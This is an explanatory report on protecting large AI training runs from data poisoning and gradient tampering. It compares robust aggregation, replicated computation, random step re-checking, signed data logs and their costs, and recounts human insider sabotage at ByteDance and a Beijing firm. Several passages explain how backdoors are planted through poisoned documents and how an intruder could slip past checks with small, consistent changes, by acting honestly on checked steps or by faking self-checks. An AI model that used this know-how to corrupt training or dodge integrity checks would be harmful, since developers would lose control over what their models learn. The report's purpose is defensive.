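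In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that poisoners and Byzantine workers differ in their effect on generalisation, which is how well a model does on data it has not seen. Poisoners must choose their data before training starts and then follow the rules, while Byzantine workers can watch all the traffic and send anything. The researchers measured stability, which is how far the error on any one example can move if a single honest training example changes. A less stable method has a weaker guarantee about new data.

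If f of the n workers are malicious, poisoning worsens the stability bound by a term that grows as

f / (n − f)

while Byzantine workers can worsen it by at least a term that grows as

√(f / (n − 2f))

With 10 malicious workers out of 25, the first expression is 0.67 and the second is 1.41. The second grows without limit as the malicious share approaches half. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so these values do not mean that Byzantine workers do twice the damage.

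Byzantine workers are more powerful than poisoners because they can react during training. In the proof, they send steady false values until they notice that one honest example has changed, then switch to a completely different value, so a tiny change in the data leads training to a different result. Poisoners cannot do this because they commit to a dataset before training starts.

The result assumes a central server that combines gradients by a particular robust rule. It also assumes convex loss functions, in which any local minimum is the lowest point overall, and language models do not have convex losses. The lower bound on harm from Byzantine workers applies only when at least a third of the workers are malicious. For one bad worker in 25, Boudou and colleagues prove only an upper bound, so the gap could be smaller or disappear.

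The two results are compatible, since the earlier one concerns which models an attacker can reach and the later one concerns performance on new data. Neither covers backdoors. For a developer, the equivalence means that an attacker who is blocked from sending false gradients may still reach the same end through the data. But it applies to a participant who supplies a whole dataset and can count on the system to learn from it, and someone who posts a few hundred web pages has much less influence. The later result suggests that an intruder who can send false gradients has an advantage, which is a modest argument against securing data first.

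### What signing and logging the data would close

The strongest objection to ranking data poisoning above gradient tampering inside a cluster is that the developer can make poisoning much harder at fairly low cost. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and a log of every filter and edit. They also recommend regularly checking each dataset's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. If the developer signs the fingerprints, a node can check each file as it loads it and reject any that someone has altered in storage or in transit.

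An intruder who controls the node can still change the text in memory after the check. To catch that, another machine has to repeat the computation on the logged text and compare the gradients. Without a trustworthy data log, both machines might start from the same altered text, so even a developer whose main worry is gradient tampering has a good reason to build the log first.

The log is also small. At about 4 bytes per token, a batch of 16 million tokens takes up 64 MB, and the text for the whole 15-trillion-token run takes up 60 TB. A single gradient for a trillion-weight model is 2 TB, so saving one for each of the run's 940,000 steps would take nearly 1.9 million TB. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that keeping the weights and gradients from every step would run into serious storage limits.

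None of this removes poison that was in the source data from the start. A signature shows that a document has not changed since the developer signed it, so a web page poisoned before signing still passes the check. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to record the web address and collection time of each document, and which model wrote any synthetic text. Once a developer has found one poisoned page, these records help to trace others from the same source and to work out which models trained on them, but the developer needs another way to find the first one.

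That job falls to filters, and they would have to be extremely good. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents lets through one in a thousand, so an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that that many documents would make up about 0.0003 per cent of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. They add that a filter this strict would in practice also throw out a lot of harmless text and make the model worse. Filters should do better against backdoors that need many poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues used 500,000, and the same filter would force an attacker to publish 500 million to get that many through. Both calculations assume that the filter catches new kinds of poison as reliably as the kinds its developer tested it on. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, an attack on post-training data in which a language model that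 had been told exactly how the poison worked still failed to pick it out.

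## What protecting gradients costs in speed, money and model quality

To guard against false gradients, a developer can combine the workers' gradients by a rule that limits outliers, have several workers compute each gradient, or repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. Each defence uses computing time that could have gone into a better model. The usual measure of this is the share of training throughput lost. Some defences also make the model slightly worse.

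If 25 workers train a model with a trillion weights on 16 million tokens per step, each worker processes 640,000 tokens and produces a 2 TB gradient.

### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule such as the median. For each weight, the cluster sorts the workers' 25 proposed values and takes the thirteenth. If one value is false, however extreme, the result still lies between the two middle honest values. The trimmed mean, a compromise between the median and the average, drops the b largest and b smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. With b = 1, it keeps 23 of the 25 values.

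Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues' 2017 paper, compares whole gradients. If the developer expects at most f of the n workers to be malicious, Krum gives each gradient xᵢ the score

s(xᵢ) = (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f gradients closest to xᵢ, counting xᵢ itself. It uses the gradient with the lowest score and discards the others. A variant called MultiKrum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, and Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners clearly prefer it.

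These rules need the individual gradients, but the machines in a ring pass on only running totals. If three machines' gradients for some weight are 1, 2 and 9, the total is 12 and the median is 2. If they are 3, 4 and 5, the total is still 12 but the median is 4, so the median can't be computed from the total alone.

Collecting all 25 gradients on one server would require sending it 50 TB per step. A better approach is to split the gradient into 25 blocks and put each worker in charge of one. Every worker sends each block to the worker in charge of it, which takes the median and sends the result to everyone. Each worker then sends almost 4 TB per step, which is no more than a ring needs, because a ring's traffic is roughly twice the size of the gradient (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, in *Agora*). Krum can use the same arrangement, because each worker can compute its block's share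 of every distance and send only those sums.

The blocks need more memory because each worker must hold 25 versions of its block. That comes to 2 TB across all workers, or half a gigabyte on each of 4,000 GPUs. The traffic will probably be slower, since it has to cross the whole cluster instead of passing between neighbours. A worker can also report a false median for its block, so the developer has to check the combining step too.

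The extra computation is a smaller problem than early experiments suggested. Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock (2024) note in *dSTAR* that the work for an average or a trimmed mean grows in proportion to the number of workers, while Krum's grows with the square of that number. With 25 workers, Krum compares 300 pairs of gradients, which takes about 10¹⁵ operations. The training step itself takes about 10²⁰, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, so even Krum adds only about 0.001% to the computation.

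### What the rules do to the model

The bigger cost of a median is noise. Each worker's gradient differs from the ideal one because the worker has read only a small sample of text. If this noise is Gaussian with variance σ² for a given weight, then over n workers

Var(mean) = σ²/n

Var(median) ≈ 1 / (4n·p(0)²) = (π/2)·σ²/n ≈ 1.57·σ²/n

where p(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)) is the height of the bell curve at its centre. (The formula is for large n, and the factor is slightly lower with 25 workers.) To get back to the noise level of the average, the developer needs about 57 per cent more text per step. This is an upper estimate of the cost, because noise is only one of the things that limit how fast a model learns, and a developer with very large batches has some to spare.

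A trimmed mean with b = 1 adds only a few per cent to the variance. Krum keeps one gradient out of 25, so its variance is roughly 25 times that of the average. Choosing the most central gradient hardly reduces the variance, because with so many weights all the honest gradients lie at about the same distance from the centre. MultiKrum with m = 24 discards only one worker's text, or 4 per cent of the batch.

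A median can also stop a model from learning about rare things. Suppose a chemical's name appears in only one worker's text, and that worker sends a gradient of 25 for a weight connected with the name while the other 24 send 0. The average is 1, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0. Shuffling the text doesn't solve this, but giving each worker more text per step would help, because fewer words would be rare within a worker's share.

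Yan and colleagues measured the accuracy lost when nobody attacks, using 25 simulated workers and a small model that sorts pictures of clothing into ten categories. Averaging gave 89.65 per cent accuracy, a trimmed mean 89.44 and Krum 88.22. The losses are small, but sorting images into ten common categories is a poor test of how well a language model would learn rare facts.

### What the rules guarantee

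Bareilles and colleagues define a robustness coefficient κ* that describes the worst an attacker can do to a rule. If F is the rule's output and x̄ the average of the honest gradients, κ* is the largest possible value of

‖F − x̄‖² / (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest workers)

They prove that no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), and they give tighter limits for Krum and MultiKrum. With one malicious worker in 25, their formulas give:

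| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.043 | – |
| Krum | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| MultiKrum, m = 24 | 0.17 | 1.8 |

In the first row, a single intruder can, in the worst case, shift the result by about a fifth of the typical distance between an honest gradient and the honest average. Sampling noise in the average of 24 honest gradients is about the same size, but it changes direction from step to step and largely cancels out over many steps, whereas an intruder can keep pushing the same way.

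One remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients over many steps. This shrinks the differences between honest workers, so an intruder has less room to hide among them. It also means that each worker has to store its own running average, another 2 TB or more. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, prove that with this method the gradient eventually falls to at most

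4κζ

plus terms that vanish as training goes on. Here κ is a similar measure of how robust the rule is, and ζ measures how much the workers' data differ. A company that shuffles its text before handing it out has a ζ near zero, so the remaining error almost disappears. Like the earlier convergence proofs, this one does not rule out a backdoor in the finished model.

Rules with good theoretical properties have also failed in practice. Yan and colleagues made 35 per cent of their workers malicious and tried two published attacks. In the first, the malicious workers send gradients slightly to one side of the honest average, within the normal spread. This cut accuracy under the trimmed mean to 16.55 per cent, where guessing would give 10, but hardly affected Krum. In the second, they send the honest average with its sign reversed, which cut accuracy under Krum to 40.84 per cent. An intruder on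 one node of one worker has far less influence, but a developer still can't assume that a rule that stops one attack will stop another.

### Computing every gradient several times

A developer can avoid the loss of quality by having several workers compute the gradient of the same text. Honest workers should get the same answer, so a majority vote removes the false ones. If q workers are malicious, the vote needs 2q + 1 copies, so that at least q + 1 honest copies outnumber at most q false ones. Guarding against a single malicious worker therefore triples the computation.

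Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, proved that no cleverer scheme gets by with fewer copies if the developer wants to recover the exact sum of the honest gradients in every step. The resulting model is identical to one that nobody attacked. They tested their system on ResNet-152, an image model, with 45 ordinary servers, five of them malicious. They compared it with undefended averaging and with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the gradients is smallest. The times are in seconds per step:

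| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, majority vote | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

DRACO took 2.3 times as long as plain averaging and the geometric median 8.5 times as long, but neither figure applies to a frontier model. The servers exchanged data slowly and processed only four images each per step, so computing gradients took less than 6 per cent of an undefended step. DRACO made that part take almost 13 times as long, yet the total only slightly more than doubled. In a large language model, computation normally takes most of the time, so protecting against five false workers would slow training by close to the full factor of 11.

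The geometric median looks slow for the opposite reason. A single server combined all the gradients, and the work that takes depends on the number of weights and workers, not the amount of data. Combining would take a much smaller share of the time if each worker processed 640,000 tokens per step and the cluster split the work.

A later system, *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021), limits how many gradients attackers can corrupt when there are too many malicious workers for voting to guarantee correct results. In the grouped version of DRACO, three workers might compute the same gradients and vote on the result, so two malicious workers in one group win every vote there. *ByzShield* spreads the work so that any two workers share at most one piece. With 15 workers and three copies of each piece, two well-placed attackers can corrupt 20 per cent of the gradients under the grouped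 scheme but only 4 per cent under *ByzShield*.

However, ByzShield took much longer to train a model. In a test with 25 workers, five copies of each gradient and another small image model, a full training run took 10.81 hours, compared with 3.14 hours for a plain median. Each worker had to send five separate gradients instead of one. For a trillion-weight model, each worker would have to send 10 TB per step before the cluster combined any gradients.

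Redundant work can also identify malicious workers. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, assign a separate piece of each batch to every possible group of workers of a chosen size, so every pair of workers shares some work. If q workers are malicious, any worker that disagrees with more than q others must be one of them. With 25 workers in groups of three, each step would have 2,300 pieces. Konstantinidis and colleagues warn that this requires large batches, but a batch of 16 million tokens would give a manageable 7,000 or so tokens per piece, though three workers would still have to process each one.

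*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) combines replication with robust aggregation. Each worker computes gradients on d pieces of data, which overlap with other workers' pieces, and sends their average. The overlap makes the honest workers' averages more alike, so a robust rule can combine them with less error. The developer can choose any d, and training then takes d times the computation.

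Full replication requires at least two copies of the computation. If two workers' results differ, something is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which worker caused it. *Verde* (2025) describes a referee who narrows the dispute down to a single operation and repeats only that. If at least one worker is honest, two copies and a little refereeing are enough, so the computation doubles instead of tripling.

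### Repeating a random sample of steps

Most steps don't need a second copy if the developer only wants to catch an intruder eventually. Suppose a separate group of machines repeats a random share p of the steps, and the intruder corrupts k steps. Each corrupted step escapes the check with probability 1 − p, so if the checks are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The extra computation is also p, because repeating 1 per cent of the steps takes 1 per cent more work:

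| Corrupted steps | Caught when checking 1% | Caught when checking 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Random checks are good at catching attacks spread over many steps. If the developer repeats a random 1 per cent of steps, an intruder who slips one poisoned document into each of 250 steps has only an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection. The checks are much less likely to catch short attacks, some of which may succeed, at least for a while. Pythia learned Souly and colleagues' German backdoor from about four poisoned batches, and one worker in 25 could imitate such a batch with an oversized gradient if nobody monitored gradient lengths. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of four corrupted steps by random checks alone, the developer would have to repeat 53 per cent of the run.

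The formula also holds only if the checker can repeat any single step, which requires the weights from just before that step. If the developer saves the weights only every 1,000 steps, the checker would naturally check whole blocks of 1,000 steps between saved versions. An intruder who corrupts 300 steps within one block then faces a 1 per cent chance of detection, rather than 95 per cent. The developer could avoid this by sending the checking machines the new weights after every step, which adds 2 TB of traffic per step for each copy of the model they keep.

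The intruder must also not know in advance which steps the developer will check, or they could behave honestly in just those steps. As a simple precaution, every worker can record a fingerprint of its gradient before anyone draws the random number that decides what to check. The worker then cannot change its gradient later. Each fingerprint takes a few dozen bytes, so the developer can keep one for every worker and step.

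*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan et al., 2026) argues that random sampling fails because some attacks can ruin training within a few steps. This objection is serious when strangers train a model together with no one in charge, but it matters less to a company that can go back to saved weights. For a hidden backdoor, the company only has to find the false gradient before it releases the model, so the checks can run weeks behind training and need not slow it.

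### When honest machines disagree

Both replication and random checks compare results that should be identical, but machines that nobody has tampered with often produce slightly different results. Computers round numbers after every operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums in different ways depending on the type of chip, the software version and how many chips share the work. The resulting differences are tiny, but they completely change the fingerprint of the result.

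Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy ensured in their experiments that all honest workers returned identical gradients, and suggested grouping nearly equal ones where that is impossible. But this tolerance lets an intruder make small changes undetected. Suppose the developer ignores differences of up to 0.1 per cent of a gradient's length. One malicious worker in 25 can then shift the average by 0.004 per cent per step without failing any check. If the shifts always point in the same direction, they add up to about 38 full steps over a run of 940,000. Honest rounding errors of the same size would add up to only about 0.04 of a step, because they point in random directions.

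The developer could also add up the discrepancies from thousands of checked steps and see whether they cancel. Rounding errors should mostly cancel, while a steady push in one direction would accumulate. This check might fail if rounding has a consistent bias, and it would probably miss an intruder who tampered only occasionally.

The alternative is to force all machines to do every sum in the same order. *Verde* includes a library of operations that give identical results down to the last bit. These operations added less than 30 per cent to the time for large matrix multiplications, the main work in a language model, and around 60 per cent to the time for training a Llama model with a billion weights on one Nvidia A100 chip. Because the developer doesn't know beforehand which steps the checker will repeat, the whole run has to use the slower operations. Checking 1 per cent of the steps could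 then increase total computation by 31 to 61 per cent. The increase might be smaller for a company whose machines all have the same chips and software, since much of the difficulty comes from differences between machines. An outside inspector who repeats part of a run on other hardware doesn't have that advantage.

### How large the tests have been

Dolatabadi and colleagues appear to have run the largest test of a defence on a language model between 2025 and 2026, using a model with 4 billion weights. They split the model over 176 machines, each holding a few layers. Trusted machines between the layers compared every intermediate result with a running average of earlier ones. After 5,000 steps under attack, the model's error was 3.714, against 3.668 for an unattacked model. The defence caught 69 per cent of the malicious machines, and 5 per cent of the machines it flagged were honest. The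 team describes the added computation as minimal, because it grows only in proportion to the size of the intermediate results. But all traffic between layers must pass through the trusted machines, which could be a greater burden than the computation in a cluster with very fast internal links.

Tests of robust aggregation on language models have been smaller. Dolatabadi and colleagues also added Krum and a related rule to a model with 0.6 billion weights, with eight machines for each group of layers, and found no significant effect on training. Krum picks one gradient from the eight, which should have made the gradients several times noisier, so the result suggests that short runs can tolerate considerable noise. Bolatov and colleagues ran tests on handwritten digit recognition, with 20 workers, and on a small language model that predicts one character at a time.

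Meta's Llama 3 run trained 405 billion weights on 16,384 GPUs, according to Avraham and colleagues. That is about 100 times as many weights as in the largest test of a defence, and about 90 times as many GPUs if each of the 176 machines had one. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and Si and colleagues have since described clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion weights, larger than Dolatabadi and colleagues' model, on 330 computers that volunteers connected over the internet. They studied how the run handled computers that failed or left, not deliberate attacks.

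The length of a training run may matter more than the size of the model. A defence that lets through a little tampering in every step can look harmless after 5,000 steps and still let an intruder achieve a great deal over 940,000. The known overheads should be easier to estimate for larger runs, because repeating a computation adds the same proportion of work whatever its size. Communication overhead is less certain because it varies with the layout of each cluster.

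### The price in dollars

If a defence takes away a share c of training speed, the run needs 1/(1 − c) times as much machine time. For a run that would otherwise cost C, the extra cost is

C · c / (1 − c)

Suppose a newer model costs $500 million, about two and a half times the highest estimate that RAND cited in 2024, and that all of this pays for computing time. A loss of 1 per cent of speed then costs about $5 million:

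| Defence | Extra computation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 1% of steps | 1% | $5 million |
| MultiKrum, discarding one worker in 25 | 4% | $21 million |
| Bit-identical arithmetic throughout | 30–60% | $150–300 million |
| Median, if noise limits progress | up to 57% | up to $285 million |
| Two copies and a referee | 100% | $500 million |
| Three copies, for one false worker | 200% | $1 billion |
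| Eleven copies, for five false workers | 1,000% | $5 billion |

A developer who relies on comparing two or more copies bit for bit also incurs the overhead of keeping the arithmetic identical in each copy. Confidential computing, which tries to stop an intruder from producing false gradients, adds its own overhead.

No developer is likely to spend another $1 billion to guard against one false worker. If the budget is fixed at $500 million, running three copies leaves about $167 million worth of training, which would produce a weaker model than competitors could build for the same money. Random checks are much easier to justify. For $5 million, they give a developer a good chance of catching any attack that lasts for hundreds of steps, provided that its machines already produce identical results or that it can accept a small tolerance. The developer can find out which is true at little cost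 by repeating some steps on spare machines and measuring how far the results differ.

Calendar time may matter as much as money. Avraham and colleagues note that faults interrupted the Llama 3 run 419 times in 54 days, so developers already tolerate some delay. Random checks need not add more, because they can run on separate machines. A median has to be computed before the next step can begin. If the developer also needs 57 per cent more text and has no extra machines to process it, a 54-day run takes 85 days.

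## The case for protecting gradients inside one company's cluster

A rival company or government may not need a copy of a developer's model if it can delay the model by a month or make it turn out worse than planned. A cap on outbound traffic does not stop this kind of sabotage, and an attacker already inside the cluster does not need to get harmful text past the developer's filters.

Gradient tampering also leaves little evidence. A false gradient sits in a chip's memory for a few seconds. Once the workers have averaged it and updated the weights, the next step overwrites it, and its effect on the weights is mixed with that of every other step. By contrast, someone stealing the model's weights has to send hundreds of gigabytes through a connection the developer can watch, and a poisoned document stays in the dataset, where an investigator can read it years later.

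Damage from gradient tampering can also look like an ordinary training problem. While training its PaLM model, Google saw the error jump suddenly about 20 times, with no sign of an attacker. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the engineers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped a few hundred batches of data. An intruder who caused a few more jumps like these would do the developer little harm, but one who corrupted the gradients subtly, so that the model only fell short of expectations, might keep engineers searching for weeks for a mistake in their own settings.

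Late discovery is what makes tampering expensive. If it starts after a fraction s of a run that costs C, and the developer finds out only at the end, going back to a version saved before the tampering means repeating training worth

C · (1 − s)

If tampering started a fifth of the way through a $500 million run, retraining from that point would cost $400 million. If nobody can tell when it started, the developer may have to begin again. Retraining isn't always necessary. Souly and colleagues almost removed a simple backdoor with brief further training. A developer who knows what the hidden behaviour is could try the same, but this is much harder when nobody has identified the behaviour.

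### What happened at ByteDance

Insiders have interfered with AI training for reasons unrelated to owning a model. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for such interference (Fortune, 2024). Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes the company's statement that the damage was limited to a research project in its commercial technology team. ByteDance said that its commercial products and large models were unaffected, and called rumours about 8,000 GPUs and losses of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

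ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* mentions code manipulation and unauthorised modifications. Lv, in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, repeats an online rumour that he inserted broken code using malware connected with Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models. None of these accounts makes clear whether the code falsified gradients, changed settings or simply crashed other people's jobs. If it altered the weight updates in any way, it violated gradient integrity.

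The court found that Tian had breached his contract. According to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, it ordered him to forfeit all his wages and pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. Tian gave his account to Bloomberg, but other outlets give differing versions of it. United Daily News reports him saying that he shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. The Hong Kong paper am730 reports him admitting that he deliberately disrupted and contaminated other people's training because he thought their projects less valuable than his own and wanted the computing power himself. He has since raised about $30 million for an AI company, so the penalty may not deter others much.

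The ByteDance case shows that someone with ordinary access may have a motive to sabotage training and may manage to do so for weeks. It doesn't show that anyone could steer a model towards a chosen behaviour, and a frontier run should be much more closely guarded than that project was. No developer has publicly reported malicious gradient tampering in a frontier run.

### Whether states would sabotage a rival's training

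In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang make the best-known argument that states would sabotage a rival's AI training. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI if sabotage could prevent it. They describe escalating measures that end with physical attacks on data centres. Among the milder ones, insiders tamper with weights or training data, and hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs worse than expected. They expect the threat of these measures to deter states from racing for dominance, and call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

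Critics have mostly attacked the claim about deterrence. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can't see each other's progress well enough to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) share that concern in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, and also doubt that a state could be confident of stopping a determined rival. Quiet sabotage is particularly unsuited to deterrence, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and a developer who believes that someone is degrading its gradients will start checking them.

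A developer can accept all these criticisms and still have reason to worry, because sabotage might ruin a training run even if it fails to keep the peace between great powers. A state that only wants to gain six months does not need its rival to know why the model underperformed.

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, warn that states target servers, AI chips and networking equipment to install backdoors, steal secrets or enable sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues, in their SL5 draft, also assume an opponent who may want to hold a developer back. Neither document is based on a known case of a state corrupting a training run. The clearest insider case involving a foreign state's interests was a theft. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages of AI secrets for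 China's benefit (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

A successful covert operation might never become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Without a known case as direct evidence, the argument about states depends on motive and on precedents such as Stuxnet.

### Chips that return wrong answers

Developers have reason to check gradients even without an attacker, because chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests. Error-correcting codes protect numbers stored in memory, but they don't catch a multiplication that was already wrong when its result was stored.

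Google's Gemini team expected such errors to affect training every week or two (*Gemini*, 2023). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of the 419 unplanned interruptions in Meta's training run to silent data corruption, or one every nine days on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every day and a half. Meta's engineers later put the rate of such faults at roughly one device in a thousand, which would be about 100 chips in the larger cluster (*How Meta Keeps Its AI Hardware Reliable*, 2025). The figures for the two training runs count only errors that someone noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

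It is less clear whether the unnoticed errors matter. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the same training computation on healthy machines and on machines that had failed hardware tests. Most errors changed the gradients only slightly, but some models still ended up with noticeably different weights, and some had sudden jumps in training loss. Different weights aren't necessarily worse, since two error-free runs also end up with different weights when their data is shuffled differently.

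Developers already look for these faults. Google's Gemini team tested idle machines for faulty chips and kept spares ready. They also made their computations repeatable, so they could rerun a suspicious step and find the machine at fault. This is close to the recomputation that would expose gradient tampering. A developer who has built it for reliability has already solved part of the problem of untampered machines producing different results, and could use it for random security checks with little extra engineering work.

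### When an intruder chooses the fault

A check that works well against random faults may do little against an intruder, who can choose faults that the check will miss. Bfloat16, a common number format in training, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. If a gradient entry is 0.001, flipping its top scale bit turns it into about 3 × 10³⁵, an obvious error, while flipping its last digit bit changes it by less than 1 per cent. Random faults hit both kinds of bit, so a developer who watches for enormous values will eventually notice a bad chip. An intruder can make only small changes that all push in the same direction.

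The same problem affects the checksums that engineers use to test matrix multiplication. Huang and Abraham described the method in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984). Take the multiplication

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where semicolons separate the rows. Adding up the columns of the first matrix gives (4 6), and multiplying that by the second gives (62 72). The columns of the answer must add up to the same totals, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a faulty chip returns 20 instead of 19, the first column comes to 63 and the check fails. But an intruder can return 20 and also change the 43 to 42, and the column will still come to 62.

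The remedy is to multiply the rows by random weights that the intruder can't predict before adding them. *Probabilistic Machines Can Use Less Running Time* (Freivalds, 1977) describes a similar method. With weights of 1 and 3, the first column should come to 19 + 3·43 = 148, but the altered column comes to 20 + 3·42 = 146, so the developer can detect the change. For matrices with n rows and columns, the check takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for the usual multiplication, so it adds very little computation to a large one. The developer also has to allow for small differences caused by rounding.

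The larger obstacle is that a node would normally check its own work, because sending every intermediate result to another machine would overwhelm the network. Self-checking is adequate for detecting faulty chips, but an intruder who controls the node can skip the check and report that it passed.

| Check | Random chip fault | Fault chosen by an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the error and gradient length | Finds large faults | Misses small, steady changes |
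| Test calculations on idle chips | Finds chips that fail often | Misses tampering that stops during tests |
| Checksums inside the node | Finds most wrong products | Misses everything if the intruder controls the check |
| Repeating random steps on other machines | Finds chips that fail often | Finds tampering that lasts hundreds of steps |

Only the last check works about equally well in both columns, and it still misses changes smaller than the allowance for rounding. It can also miss rare random faults. If a developer repeats 1 per cent of steps, a chip that gets every step wrong will be caught after about 100 steps, or around eight minutes in a run of 940,000 steps over 54 days. A chip that errs once in 10,000 steps will probably escape detection for the whole run.

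Catching a false gradient also leaves the developer to decide what it was. If a cluster has around 100 faulty chips and probably no intruder, engineers will naturally blame a chip and replace it. That could remove the intruder from one node but leave them with whatever access got them there, and leave the earlier changes in the weights. A sensible test would be to run the suspect chip by itself with clean software. A chip that still makes the same mistake is probably just broken. If it works perfectly, or if similar errors appear on other nodes and push the weights in the same direction, the developer should suspect tampering. (Some genuine faults come and go with heat or load, so a chip that passes doesn't prove an attack.)

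### What recent guidance recommends

Guo and Tomlinson treat wrong computations as a reliability problem. For silent errors they recommend software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. They also describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines repeat only the part of a step that a fault has lost or corrupted, instead of going back to an earlier checkpoint. Replay starts after someone has noticed a fault, but a false gradient can go unnoticed because it arrives on time and in the right format. A developer could use the same software to repeat steps at random, but Guo and Tomlinson don't propose this, and they don't discuss machines that deliberately send false gradients.

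NIST's draft recommends "zero trust", in which every user, device and program has to prove its identity continuously, even inside the cluster. This would make it harder for an intruder to move from one node to the next. But a subverted training node has a valid identity, so the cluster would still accept its false gradients. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026, and the final version may differ.

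The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys widely used security standards and concludes that they were not designed for AI training. Conventional security inspects traffic at the boundary of a network or between its parts. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between the chips, and there may be too much of it to inspect in transit. The think tank therefore wants new places to monitor and enforce security inside the cluster, and a shared vocabulary for incidents such as training sabotage and the poisoning of saved weights.

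The survey emphasizes saved weights because they are both a portable copy of the model and the means of recovering from a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards don't adequately cover their integrity, and recommends strong integrity checks and tight access controls on the storage that holds them. These measures help against someone who swaps one saved version for another, but not if the false gradients came first, because the cluster will then save the damaged weights and sign them as usual. A developer who wants to recover from tampering therefore needs old versions as well as signed ones. The Foundation's advice to plan for intruders who stay undetected for a long time also supports keeping old versions.

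It also warns that the cost of idle machines complicates the response to an incident. If a $500 million run lasts 54 days, each day costs about $9.3 million. Few managers would stop the run for a day over one odd-looking gradient, so a developer would have to decide beforehand what evidence justifies a pause.

### What ordinary security would stop

Most of the known damage came from failures that a developer could fix without changing how it handles gradients. If Tian altered shared code, requiring a second person to approve every change and allowing nodes to run only approved, signed software would have made this much harder. These rules take engineers' time but hardly slow a training step.

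Another Chinese case supports this reply even more strongly. Sing Tao Headline (2026) reports that an engineer at a Beijing company logged in to a server cluster in September 2024 with an old password, about a month after his department was supposed to have moved off it. He set it to delete another department's files. Nobody noticed for 17 hours, by which time the system had deleted 89 TB, including training material and models, and the company's AI training had stopped. Prosecutors found that he wanted to free up storage for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. Recomputing gradients would not have helped, but the company could have prevented the deletion by cancelling his account and restricting who could delete files.

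Ordinary security measures also protect gradients directly against some attacks. Guo and Tomlinson warn that when a developer trains one model in several data centres, an attacker may intercept the traffic between them. Encrypting and authenticating that traffic prevents anyone on the route from altering a gradient unnoticed, and takes far less work than checking the computation itself.

These measures have gaps, though, and skilled attackers are the most likely to exploit those gaps. A signature shows only that the developer approved a program, which may already have been compromised. In December 2022 an attacker inserted a malicious component into test versions of PyTorch, the software that many developers use for training. A company that had signed and installed one of those versions would have approved the malicious component along with the rest of the software.

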